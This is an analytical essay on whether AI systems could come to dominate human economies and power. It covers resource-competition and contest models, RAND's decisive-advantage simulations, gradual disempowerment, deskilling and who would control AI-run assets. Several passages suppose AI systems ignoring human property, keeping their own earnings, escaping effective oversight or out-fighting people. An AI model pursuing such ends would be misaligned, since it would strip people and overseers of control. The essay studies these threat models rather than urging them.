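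The ecologist David Tilman's rule is that when populations compete for the same limiting resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of it displaces the others. In a simple model, a population grows at the rate bR − m, where R is the amount of unused resource, b is how well the population turns it into growth, and m is the rate at which the population shrinks without it. The population breaks even at R* = m/b. If AI breaks even at 2 units and humans at 5, AI keeps growing until only 2 units are left, and humans start to decline once the level falls below 5. Tilman and his colleagues confirmed the rule with diatoms, algae that need silicate for their shells. The species that could reduce silicate to the lower level eliminated the other.

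In a market, the equivalent of R* is the highest price a buyer can pay and still break even. Scarcity raises the price, and the buyers who can pay least drop out first. Data centres can pay a lot for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. If the computing equipment in a $41 billion campus lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 20, the campus costs about $700 for each megawatt-hour it uses, excluding the electricity itself. A rise in the price of electricity from $60 to $120 per megawatt-hour would increase total costs by only 8%. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the same rise would add $840 to the cost of a tonne of metal that might sell for $3,000.

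Data centres already use an unusually large share of Ireland's electricity. They took 22% in 2024 and could take 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Other users wouldn't have to get less if total supply grew by about 13%, which would allow for the higher share while their consumption stayed constant. Competition for electricity becomes harmful when supply can't keep up, and UBS finds that AI demand is already contributing to higher electricity prices.

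### Where the ecological analogy fails

People who own land or power plants have some protection when AI growth raises the price of those resources. Suppose the land that feeds one person could earn $60 a day as a site for solar panels, and that person's work is worth $40 a day to businesses run by AI. A tenant living on that wage can no longer afford food grown on the land. The landowner gains from the higher price, because they can rent the land out for $60 a day and buy food grown somewhere cheaper. Owners can lose this protection if they sell the land and spend the money.

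Even if AI systems were better than people at everything, they could still have reason to buy human work. By the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the wage covers the cost of food, as the tenant's case shows. At present the relationship is closer to cooperation than competition, since data centres need people to build and run them and people benefit from AI services, so α and β in the equations would be negative.

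Transfers could support people who own nothing and would cost little relative to a large AI economy. If AI systems produced 99 times as much as people, a tax of about 1% on AI output would double people's income.

Laws can prevent resources from going to the highest bidder. A town that refuses a data centre keeps its land and electricity even if the developer could pay far more than anyone who lives there. Governments could reserve farmland, water or a share of electricity for people in the same way.

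All these protections depend on someone being able to enforce them against the side with more resources. In the third arrangement Growiec and colleagues describe, AI systems disregard human property. Landowners would then be in the same position as tenants, and the ecological equations would predict the outcome much better.

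## When a lead widens and when rivals catch up

Limits on energy, chips and money cap how large the AI side can become, but not how competing developers and countries divide its growth. Some economists expect rivals to copy any leader, as they did with most earlier technologies. Others argue that AI is different because a leader can use its AI to get further ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) builds a model in which either can happen and derives the conditions for each.

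Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's gap until the follower has no feasible way to restore balance, barring a large outside shock. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't require a country to have the weapons or the wish to dominate anyone. A large head start doesn't qualify by itself, because the gap may close on its own.

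### A leader and a follower

The model has two economic blocs, each of which produces goods with capital, human labour and AI labour. It measures each gap between them as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

- The technology gap, x, concerns how much a unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system does the work.
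- The deployment gap, z, concerns how much AI labour each economy uses.
- The hardware gap, h, concerns the computing capacity available to run AI.
- The income gap, y, concerns output per person.

Three equations link the gaps:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months. Each λ is the effect of a gap's size on its own growth. With a λx of −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years as the follower copied the leader. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the technology gap adds to its own growth.

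The remaining terms connect one gap to another. Developers learn from running AI at scale (β), better AI spreads further through the economy (ρ), and higher income buys more hardware (μ). Hardware counts as scarce when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. The τ term then pulls deployment back, and developers learn only from the AI that the hardware can run.

The income gap is y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z), where k is the gap in other capital per person and α, capital's share of income, is 0.3. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, k quickly grows to equal x + z, and so does y. If they respond slowly, a combined technology and deployment gap (x + z) of 1 gives the leader twice the follower's income at first, and the ratio rises towards 2.7 over several decades.

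Sytsma gets four cases by combining the speed of capital with the scarcity of hardware.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | the lead widens if technology and deployment reinforce each other enough | the lead widens if income buys hardware, and hardware improves technology, fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | the same condition, but the income gap appears later | the same loop, with further delays |

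Slow capital gives a follower more time but doesn't stop a lead that is already widening. When hardware is plentiful, the equations for technology and deployment don't contain capital.

### How two shrinking gaps can widen together

The simplest case has fast capital, plentiful hardware and no remaining head start. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close by 10% a year on their own, and each feeds the other at 12%. If both gaps have size g, then

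dg/dt = −0.10g + 0.12g = 0.02g,

and the lead grows at 2% a year. If each feeds the other at only 8%, the lead shrinks at 2% a year. Gaps of unequal size soon become equal, because the difference between them shrinks by about a fifth each year in both examples. So each gap can be self-correcting and the two can still diverge together.

When the gaps close at different rates, the boundary is the point where both hold steady. The technology gap holds steady if β·z equals the amount that copying removes, −λx·x. The deployment gap holds steady if ρ·x equals −λz·z. Multiplying the two conditions and cancelling x·z gives βρ = λxλz. The lead widens if

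βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If λx is positive and λz is negative, the right-hand side is negative and the condition holds automatically.

Divergence can still be slow after the boundary is crossed. If the gap, measured as the logarithm of the income ratio, grows at 2% a year, a leader with 10% more income than its rival would be only 21% ahead after 35 years. In Sytsma's illustrative flywheel, gaps close at 20% a year but reinforce each other at 90%, so the lead grows at 70% a year and a 10% advantage in income becomes a hundredfold one in less than six years. The ratio of incomes grows faster than exponentially because its logarithm grows exponentially. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size.

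Scarce hardware slows the leader but doesn't necessarily let the follower catch up. The lead now widens if βμ > λx(λh + μ). In the flywheel example, if the hardware gap also closes at 20% a year and income feeds hardware at 10%, the lead grows at 15% a year instead of 70%. The shortage limits the leader's deployment, but the leader also has more income to spend on relieving it.

### Half the simulated leads become a hundredfold gap

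Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing their values at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow capital, and each lasted 20 simulated years. The table shows how many runs ended with the leader's income at least a hundred times the follower's.

| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
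| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Altogether, 2,024 runs (51%) reached a hundredfold gap. In about 21% of runs, the lead was the kind that closes, and this share hardly depended on the head start. In the other 28%, the lead was widening, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

The technology lead was self-reinforcing (a positive λx) in 1,942 of the cases where the gap reached a hundredfold, and these cases took about ten years on average to get there. The hardware loop accounted for another 80 cases and the development flywheel alone for 2, and these generally took longer. The flywheel rarely acts alone because scarce hardware soon limits deployment growth.

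The 51% depends heavily on the range chosen for λx, so it isn't a probability that one country will dominate. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have started with a self-reinforcing technology lead. About 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The 5% is the more relevant figure for someone who doubts that AI research will be self-reinforcing between rivals.

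The upper limit of that range is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and supposes that automated research quadruples this pace for the leader alone. If half of software progress matters for the technology gap and a quarter of the advantage survives copying, the gap grows by about 0.5 a year. That is a fixed increase, whereas a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow at a yearly rate of half its current size. Starting from 0.5, a fixed increase brings the gap to 5.5 after ten years, which makes the leader's technology about 245 times as productive. With a λx of 0.5, the gap reaches 74, a productivity ratio of about 1 followed by 32 zeros.

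### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also simulated measures against the leader, starting when its income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its deployment. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table covers only runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, and shows how many stayed below it.

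| Measure | Technology lead feeds itself | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When medium denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years if the technology lead was self-reinforcing and 4.9 years if it was not. The percentages in the right-hand column are rough because they are based on only about 80 runs.

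Acting earlier helps most against a self-reinforcing technology lead. Against such a lead, strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it starts early, roughly double its success rate if it starts when the gap reaches fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than intensity, but the results support this less clearly for the other drivers. Against those, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and when denial starts at a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

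### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. A country can then keep raising output by adding AI, without being held back by tasks that only people can do. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but considers only elasticities of substitution above one.

Extra AI labour adds much less when human work is a bottleneck. If AI already supplies ten times as much labour as people do, the appendix's formula implies that 10% more AI labour raises effective labour by about 9% with perfect substitution and about 8% with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, where human work is a bottleneck, the increase is about 1%, and it shrinks further as AI becomes more plentiful. In that case, a leader's extra deployment would do little to widen the income gap until AI could take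 over the remaining human tasks.

The model also assumes that AI reliably pursues its operators' goals and stays under human oversight, so it excludes loss of control. It leaves out alliances, sudden breakthroughs and trade between the blocs, and it holds feedback strengths constant. Trade could help a follower by giving it access to the leader's AI services, but it could also reduce the follower's reason to develop its own.

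### Leads among AI developers have been short

So far, there is little sign that a lead in AI capability compounds. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, published after Epoch's analysis in July 2026, reports that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

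Part of this turnover comes from release schedules. If two equally good companies each release a model every 14 weeks and take turns, the lead changes every 7 weeks even though neither gains on the other. But if one company were rapidly pulling away, its older models would beat its rivals' new ones, and the lead would stop changing hands.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are also fairly close behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in an analysis of October 2025. Epoch AI puts the average score gap at 8 points.

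A more recent release suggests a longer lag. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In the scores Epoch AI published with its July analysis, it has 152.7 points, just below the 153.4 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2's uncertainty range is 149.0 to 159.7, so this comparison alone can't show that open-weight developers are falling behind.

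A constant lag in months also becomes a growing gap in capability if progress speeds up. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a four-month lag equals about 5 points, but it would equal about 9 if progress doubled in speed.

Between countries, the United States has kept the lead, producing every model at the frontier since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. This is closer to the rivalry in Sytsma's model, and it shows a lasting lead but no clear sign of a steadily widening one.

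Capability scores measure only one of the model's gaps. A follower can match a leader's model while having far fewer chips to run it on and far fewer businesses using it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay summarising the RAND report, uses the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, where METR found the latest part of Anthropic's acceleration.

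### Shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying

The copying that shortens leads can also speed up the whole field. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a number for AI research that is much like Yudkowsky's k and accounts for research getting harder. Gains amplify when this number exceeds one. Burtsev extends the calculation to several developers who learn from one another through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs.

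Suppose each unit of improvement at one of three developers leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.2 at each of the other two. Without sharing, 1 unit leads to 0.7, then 0.49, and the effect dies out. With sharing, 1 unit leads to 1.1 across the field, then 1.21, and the effect grows. If each developer passed on only 0.1 to each of the others, the total would be 0.9 and the effect would die out. The arithmetic resembles Sytsma's flywheel, with developers in place of gaps.

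Self-amplification can still be slow. If an improvement takes half a year to produce further ones, an amplification factor of 1.1 per cycle makes its effect grow by at most about 21% a year. Burtsev also expects amplification to fade as researchers exhaust a given approach, until a new one makes more progress possible.

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising the field. Burtsev calls the halfway point to the limit of the current approach to AI "artificial general intelligence" and the 80% point "superintelligence". The next table shows the time until the first developer reaches the halfway point and the further time until one reaches the 80% point.

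| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to the halfway point | Further years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The open ecosystem covers the last stretch fastest despite having the least research effort, and none of its developers is self-amplifying on its own. The scenarios are illustrations with invented parameters, and they differ in several ways at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

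Nobody has measured how much improvement passes between AI developers. If a company would soon have discovered a technique itself, copying it from a rival adds less than Burtsev's calculation suggests. Still, a measurement of one company's feedback could miss the part of the loop that runs through its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 0.56 may avoid some of this error because it uses an industry-wide estimate of the return to research, which probably already reflects some sharing.

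### What catching up does to the AI share

Neither Sytsma nor Burtsev compares AI systems with people as two sides, so anything their models imply about AI dominance is an inference.

Diffusion among developers, like the theft of model weights, makes a single winner less likely without reducing the combined power of AI systems, and it can make that power grow faster. If a leading developer's AI systems start with 1 unit of resources, a follower's start with 0.5, and both grow by 30% a year, they have about 20.7 units together after ten years. If the follower also matches the leader by then through copying, the total is about 27.6.

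Copying could reduce the total if it made research less profitable. A leader whose rivals copy everything within weeks earns less from each improvement and has less money for the next. In this example, copying would have to cut both developers' growth from 30% to about 26% a year to cancel the gain. The best score on the Epoch index has kept rising steadily while the leader changed every few weeks, so any such effect hasn't been strong enough to stop progress.

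Equality between countries is just as compatible with AI dominance. Take two blocs with equal populations and equally good technology. In the leader, AI does nine times as much work as people, and in the follower it does the same amount as people. AI then does 83% of all the work. The follower could catch up by deploying as much AI as the leader, which would raise this share to 90%, or the leader could cut back to the follower's level, which would lower it to 50%. The deployment gap is zero either way, and a model that tracks only gaps can't tell the two outcomes apart. (Doing the work isn't the same as holding power.)

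A policy that prevents one country from gaining a decisive economic advantage could raise or lower AI's share of power. Denying chips to the leading country slows AI growth there. Helping a follower build its own data centres also narrows the gap, but it adds to AI growth.

People who try to keep up with AI by using it get its output, but usually not the ability to produce that output alone. Rival developers don't have this problem, because once they copy a leader's technique, they can go on using it without the leader.

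In an example with invented rates, an analyst produces 1 unit of work a year alone and 3 with AI. Over ten years, better AI raises the assisted output by 10% a year, while lack of practice reduces the analyst's unaided output by 5% a year. By the end, the analyst produces 7.8 units a year with AI and 0.6 without it. Losing access to AI would have cut output by two thirds at the start, but would cut it by 92% at the end. An economist who looked only at output would conclude that the analyst had kept pace with AI, and would miss that the analyst had become far more reliant on it.

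People can rely on AI systems without ceding power to them, just as they rely on electricity. They keep pace with the systems if they can still check what the systems do, reject it and replace them, because the extra output then adds to human resources. But their capacity to check may not grow as fast as the output. A manager who can review 40 decisions a day covers 80% of them when an AI system makes 50 a day, but less than 1% when it makes 5,000. The manager still has the right to overrule the system but rarely has the information to do so.

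A second AI system could do the checking. This would help if the second system didn't share the first one's faults and people could test it separately. Open-weight models reduce a company's dependence on an outside supplier, but not on AI itself.

Competition makes it harder to keep checking AI systems. A company or country that is behind can deploy them faster if it reviews them less, and the leader then has a reason to do the same. The gap may stay constant while people on both sides lose the ability to overrule the systems they use.

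## Whether the gains give power to AI systems or to their owners

People can legally own AI systems and still lose the ability to overrule them. Growth models do not rule this out, because they calculate how much the machines produce, not who decides how the output is used. The gains lead to AI dominance only if they go to the AI systems themselves and greater resources bring lasting power.

### Four arrangements

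Suppose an AI system runs a shipping company better than any human manager could, and AI systems eventually run most companies. Ownership and control could then combine in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Legal owner | Who decides in practice | AI dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human direction | people | people | no |
| Ownership on paper | people | AI systems | yes, once nobody can overrule them |
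| Rule by a few | a small group | that group | no |
| AI holdings | AI systems, or nobody | AI systems | yes |

An AI system might run a shipping company whose owners want it to stop carrying coal. Under human direction, the company stops. If the owners have control only on paper, the system advises that dropping coal would ruin the company, and they give way because no employee can check this or run the ships without the system. Under rule by a few, a government seizes the fleet and uses it to cut off a rebellious province. If the AI system has its own holdings, it keeps the freight income and buys more ships.

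As overruling an AI system gets more expensive, its owners' control over it increasingly exists only on paper. Owners who would lose 1% of a year's profit by rejecting the system's advice can afford to do so whenever they feel strongly, but they will almost never reject it if they would lose the whole company.

Rule by a few people could be just as bad for everyone else as AI dominance. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would give societies less reason to care about people and make existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

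### What AI systems can own today

No country appears to let AI systems own property, though companies and other organisations can. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a patent application can't name an AI system as the inventor, because an inventor must be human.

AI systems may be able to control property even if the law doesn't let them own it. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow an AI system's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept such a company. Cryptocurrency is a simpler case, because any person or program with the secret key to an account can spend the money in it.

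Guive Assadi has suggested giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. thezvi discusses this suggestion in *Dos Capital* and expects that AI systems would then end up with all the capital, even if they respected human property, because they would be the best investors.

Current law makes it hard for AI systems to own assets, but it does little to stop humans from being owners in name only. Even where a company must have human directors, those directors can accept an AI system's recommendation every time.

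### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world without any AI system trying to take it. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for human work and thought matters even more.

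Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, mainly from wages they earn because companies need their work. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs an educated workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence can weaken in oil-rich states, where a government can live on oil revenue, buy the loyalty of an elite and give less attention to everyone else. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect as oil revenue, and machines could replace the soldiers.

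The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Because AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, harmful ideas could outlive the communities they harm.

The next step in the argument is that AI will worsen the effects of incentives that are already bad. If a market rewards addictive products, AI will design more addictive ones. Problems in one system also spread to others, because companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will rely on the state instead of employers, even though the state no longer depends on them.

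Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people might stay rich while their influence shrinks, and a more extreme one, in which they might no longer be able to afford land, energy and food. Making each AI system do what its operator wants would not prevent either outcome, because each step toward it can be something that some operator wanted.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people lose influence when others stop needing their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. These examples show that institutions can survive when people are no longer needed in one particular way. But Norway still needed human officials, police and soldiers, and full automation would end the need for all of them at about the same time.

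Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Jedlička argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and that the expectation of powerful AI could set off major conflict before it arrives. The cancelled data centres in the United States are a small example of this resistance. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate, because the state and the culture they would use to resist are under pressure too. Jedlička makes a good case that the path won't be smooth, but doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

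### How delegation feeds itself

Competition pushes companies and states to oversee AI less closely. Even without competition, delegation to AI can continue because people lose skill at work they no longer do.

Suppose an AI system does a job 80% as well as a practised person. People who delegate all of the work to it lose half their skill, and those who delegate part of it lose proportionally less. People who do all the work themselves are better than the system and have no reason to delegate. Once they have delegated more than 40% of the work, their skill falls below 80%, and it makes sense to delegate the rest. Temporary pressure to delegate, such as a staff shortage, could therefore make delegation permanent, even though the AI never got better than a practised person.

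The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one direct piece of evidence of such a loss in medicine, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

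At face value, the doctors' unaided performance fell to 79% of its former level. By the reasoning above, AI that was between 79% and 100% as good as a practised doctor could keep the work once it had taken it over. But nobody assigned the procedures at random, so the patients or the season may have differed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive.

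A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but their results after losing it showed no statistically significant improvement.

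The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The trial also measured skill after the AI was removed, when doctors knew they had to rely on themselves. Together, the studies show that loss of skill is possible, but they don't establish that it is common or large.

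Skills can also disappear because people stop learning them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training for a profession costs $300,000 and raises a person's income by $50,000 a year, so it pays off after six years. Students who expect AI to take over the profession in five years won't train for it. The resulting staff shortage gives employers a reason to switch to AI early, so the students' forecast comes true even if AI would otherwise have needed fifteen years.

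Anthropic reports that AI already leads about a quarter of its AI research, under human oversight. Whether humans are still directing that research or starting to own it only on paper depends on how well Anthropic's staff could do or judge the work without AI.

### Owners who keep the income

AI might instead make its owners extremely powerful. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines were then of little use without extra workers, so they pushed up wages. They think he will be right once machines can replace workers, because nearly all income will then go to whoever owns the machines.

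They illustrate the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient for income in the United States is 0.42 before redistribution. If all Americans' income came from the wealth they now hold, it would be about 0.75, higher than any country has recorded for income. Ownership of company shares is even more unequal, at 0.9 or above. The gap would then keep growing, as in the earlier example of two owners who save at different rates.

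On this view, AI systems are property and get nothing. Future wealth goes to the families and foundations that start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital, but capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year.

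The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people at every task, or capital that grows forever without its returns falling too low. Fast progress makes such growth harder because last year's machines become obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3% to 5% on top, capital has to earn about 34% a year before anyone adds to it. Albrecht thinks capital's share might level off at 50% to 70% of income. People would then still earn a substantial share of income from work, and companies and states would still have some reason to look after them.

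thezvi accepts the arithmetic of runaway inequality but points out that it assumes people remain the main owners of capital and that property rights hold without limit. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, compares asserting a legal claim against a superintelligence to waving an index card at the sea. These objections have force for AI systems that nobody controls. They have less force while courts and police can still switch a machine off.

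People could also lose their capital through ordinary trade. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes that humanity could live comfortably off its investments. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises the reason: rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and AI systems will know more about them than human investors do. If AI holdings grew by 30% a year and human ones by 20%, AI systems that started with 1% of all capital would have half after about 57 years. This requires AI systems to keep what they earn, which current law makes difficult. If they earn the 30% for human clients, it makes those clients richer instead.

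### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, so better tools can make people more powerful without gaining power themselves. They expect that "control will primarily be in the hands of people and organizations" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

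People could stay in control without approving each decision. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods that engineers already use for other machines. Auditors can check records afterwards, and circuit breakers can stop a system automatically when something looks wrong, as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its task requires. An AI that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need access to change prescriptions, however good it is at medicine.

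Such limits have to cover a system's total effect as well as each action. A purchasing system limited to $10,000 per order can still spend $1 billion a day if it places 100,000 orders. A company could quickly fix this with a daily cap, but it might not want to, because a system with more freedom may earn more. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can limit AI's power, while Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why they might choose not to.

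The two sides also assume different levels of AI capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence incoherent as usually described, and *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that their division of labour isn't meant to apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject scenarios of very fast progress and don't look beyond the world they describe. Their case is therefore strongest for the next few years and barely addresses whether people would keep control of AI once they were no longer capable enough to exercise it.

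### Systems that use power as people wish

If AI systems held most of the power and used it as people wanted, people might live better than they do now. They might even have more say over their lives if AI systems explained public decisions to them and argued for their interests.

A well-aligned system would presumably let people correct it. In that case people still hold the power, provided they can tell when something needs correcting. If they can't, they rely on the system's good intentions and have no way to recover if those intentions are slightly wrong or change later.

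It also matters whose wishes the systems follow. Suppose each of 100 companies tells its AI to lobby for a rule that would earn the company $1 million and cost the public $3 million. If every system obeys and succeeds, society is $200 million worse off on net. An army of obedient machines would also make it easier for a few people to rule, because it would replace soldiers who might refuse an order, one of the older protections against tyranny.

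Aligned AI could also help people cooperate. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might monitor agreements and make promises more credible, although they call this hope tenuous. The 100 companies could all gain from a pact against such lobbying if each could verify that the others kept it and each bore enough of the cost of the others' rules.

### From resources to power

Having more resources than an opponent doesn't guarantee victory. Economists describe the connection with contest success functions. The American economist Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied them to wars, elections, lawsuits and industrial disputes. If AI systems commit resources A to a contest and people commit H, the AI side's success is

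p = A^m/(A^m + H^m).

Success in a contest can mean either the chance of winning everything or the share of the prize. The exponent m, applied to each side's resources, measures the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in resources affects success. When m is 1, success is proportional to resources, which is the basic case in the survey *The theory of contests*. A side with twice its rival's resources then gets 67% of what is contested. It gets 89% when m is 3 and 59% when m is 0.5.

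Decisiveness, m, works much like the exponent in the urn model. Suppose everything is at stake, and each side's winnings become its resources for the next round. At m = 1, a lead of 2 to 1 stays at 2 to 1. At m = 3, it becomes 8 to 1 after one round and 512 to 1 after two. At m = 0.5, it shrinks towards equality.

Most property isn't at stake most of the time, and that can matter more than how decisive contests are. If AI systems hold two thirds of all resources and the law protects all but a tenth of those resources from contest, a contest with decisiveness m = 3 raises the AI systems' share only from 67% to 69%. Without that protection, their share rises to 89%.

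Hirshleifer also studied contests in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. Under one such formula, a side wins 73% whether it commits 20 units against 10 or 110 against 100. Under the ratio formula with m = 1, the side with 110 would win only 52%. If contests between AI and people depended on the difference, a small percentage lead would become decisive as both sides grew.

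### When the weaker side fights harder

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) describes a model in which the poorer side often improves its position relative to the richer one because it has more to gain from fighting. Each side divides its resources between production and conflict, and the outcome of the conflict determines how they share everything that both produce. A poor side keeps little of any extra unit it produces, because most of the total goes to its rival, so it does better to fight over what the rival produces.

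The table shows the share of total income that the poorer side ends up with in a simple version of this model, when each side makes its best choice given what the other does.

| Decisiveness m | Starts with 33% of resources | Starts with 10% | Starts with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| 3 | 42% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 29% | 5% | 0.6% |

The poorer side gains a lot of ground when decisiveness (m) is low, but by m = 5 it has lost ground in every column. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains on the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

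The paradox favours whichever side has fewer resources. That side is currently AI, but AI systems can fight only with resources that their owners can't take away, and today's systems have hardly any. If AI systems ever held most of the world's resources, the paradox would favour people.

People would fare much worse in the model if AI systems were better at fighting. If the two sides have equal resources and m is 1, but each unit AI systems put into the conflict counts as much as a hundred human units, people end up with 9% of income. People would also have to act together, which the model assumes by treating each side as a single player, and they would need weapons, communications and supplies that didn't depend on the AI systems they were fighting.

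Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power because they could do enough damage to demand a say, even if nobody needed their work. In a comment, the *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gives two reasons to doubt this. A biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens data centres. And if many people could do great damage, a state that ran mostly on machines would have a reason to want fewer people at large.

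Both sides lose resources by fighting, so they have a reason to settle. At m = 1, a poorer side that starts with a third of resources reaches equality with its rival, but the conflict uses up half of everything, so the poorer side ends with a quarter of the original total, less than it began with. Both sides would gain from agreeing to leave each other's property alone, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

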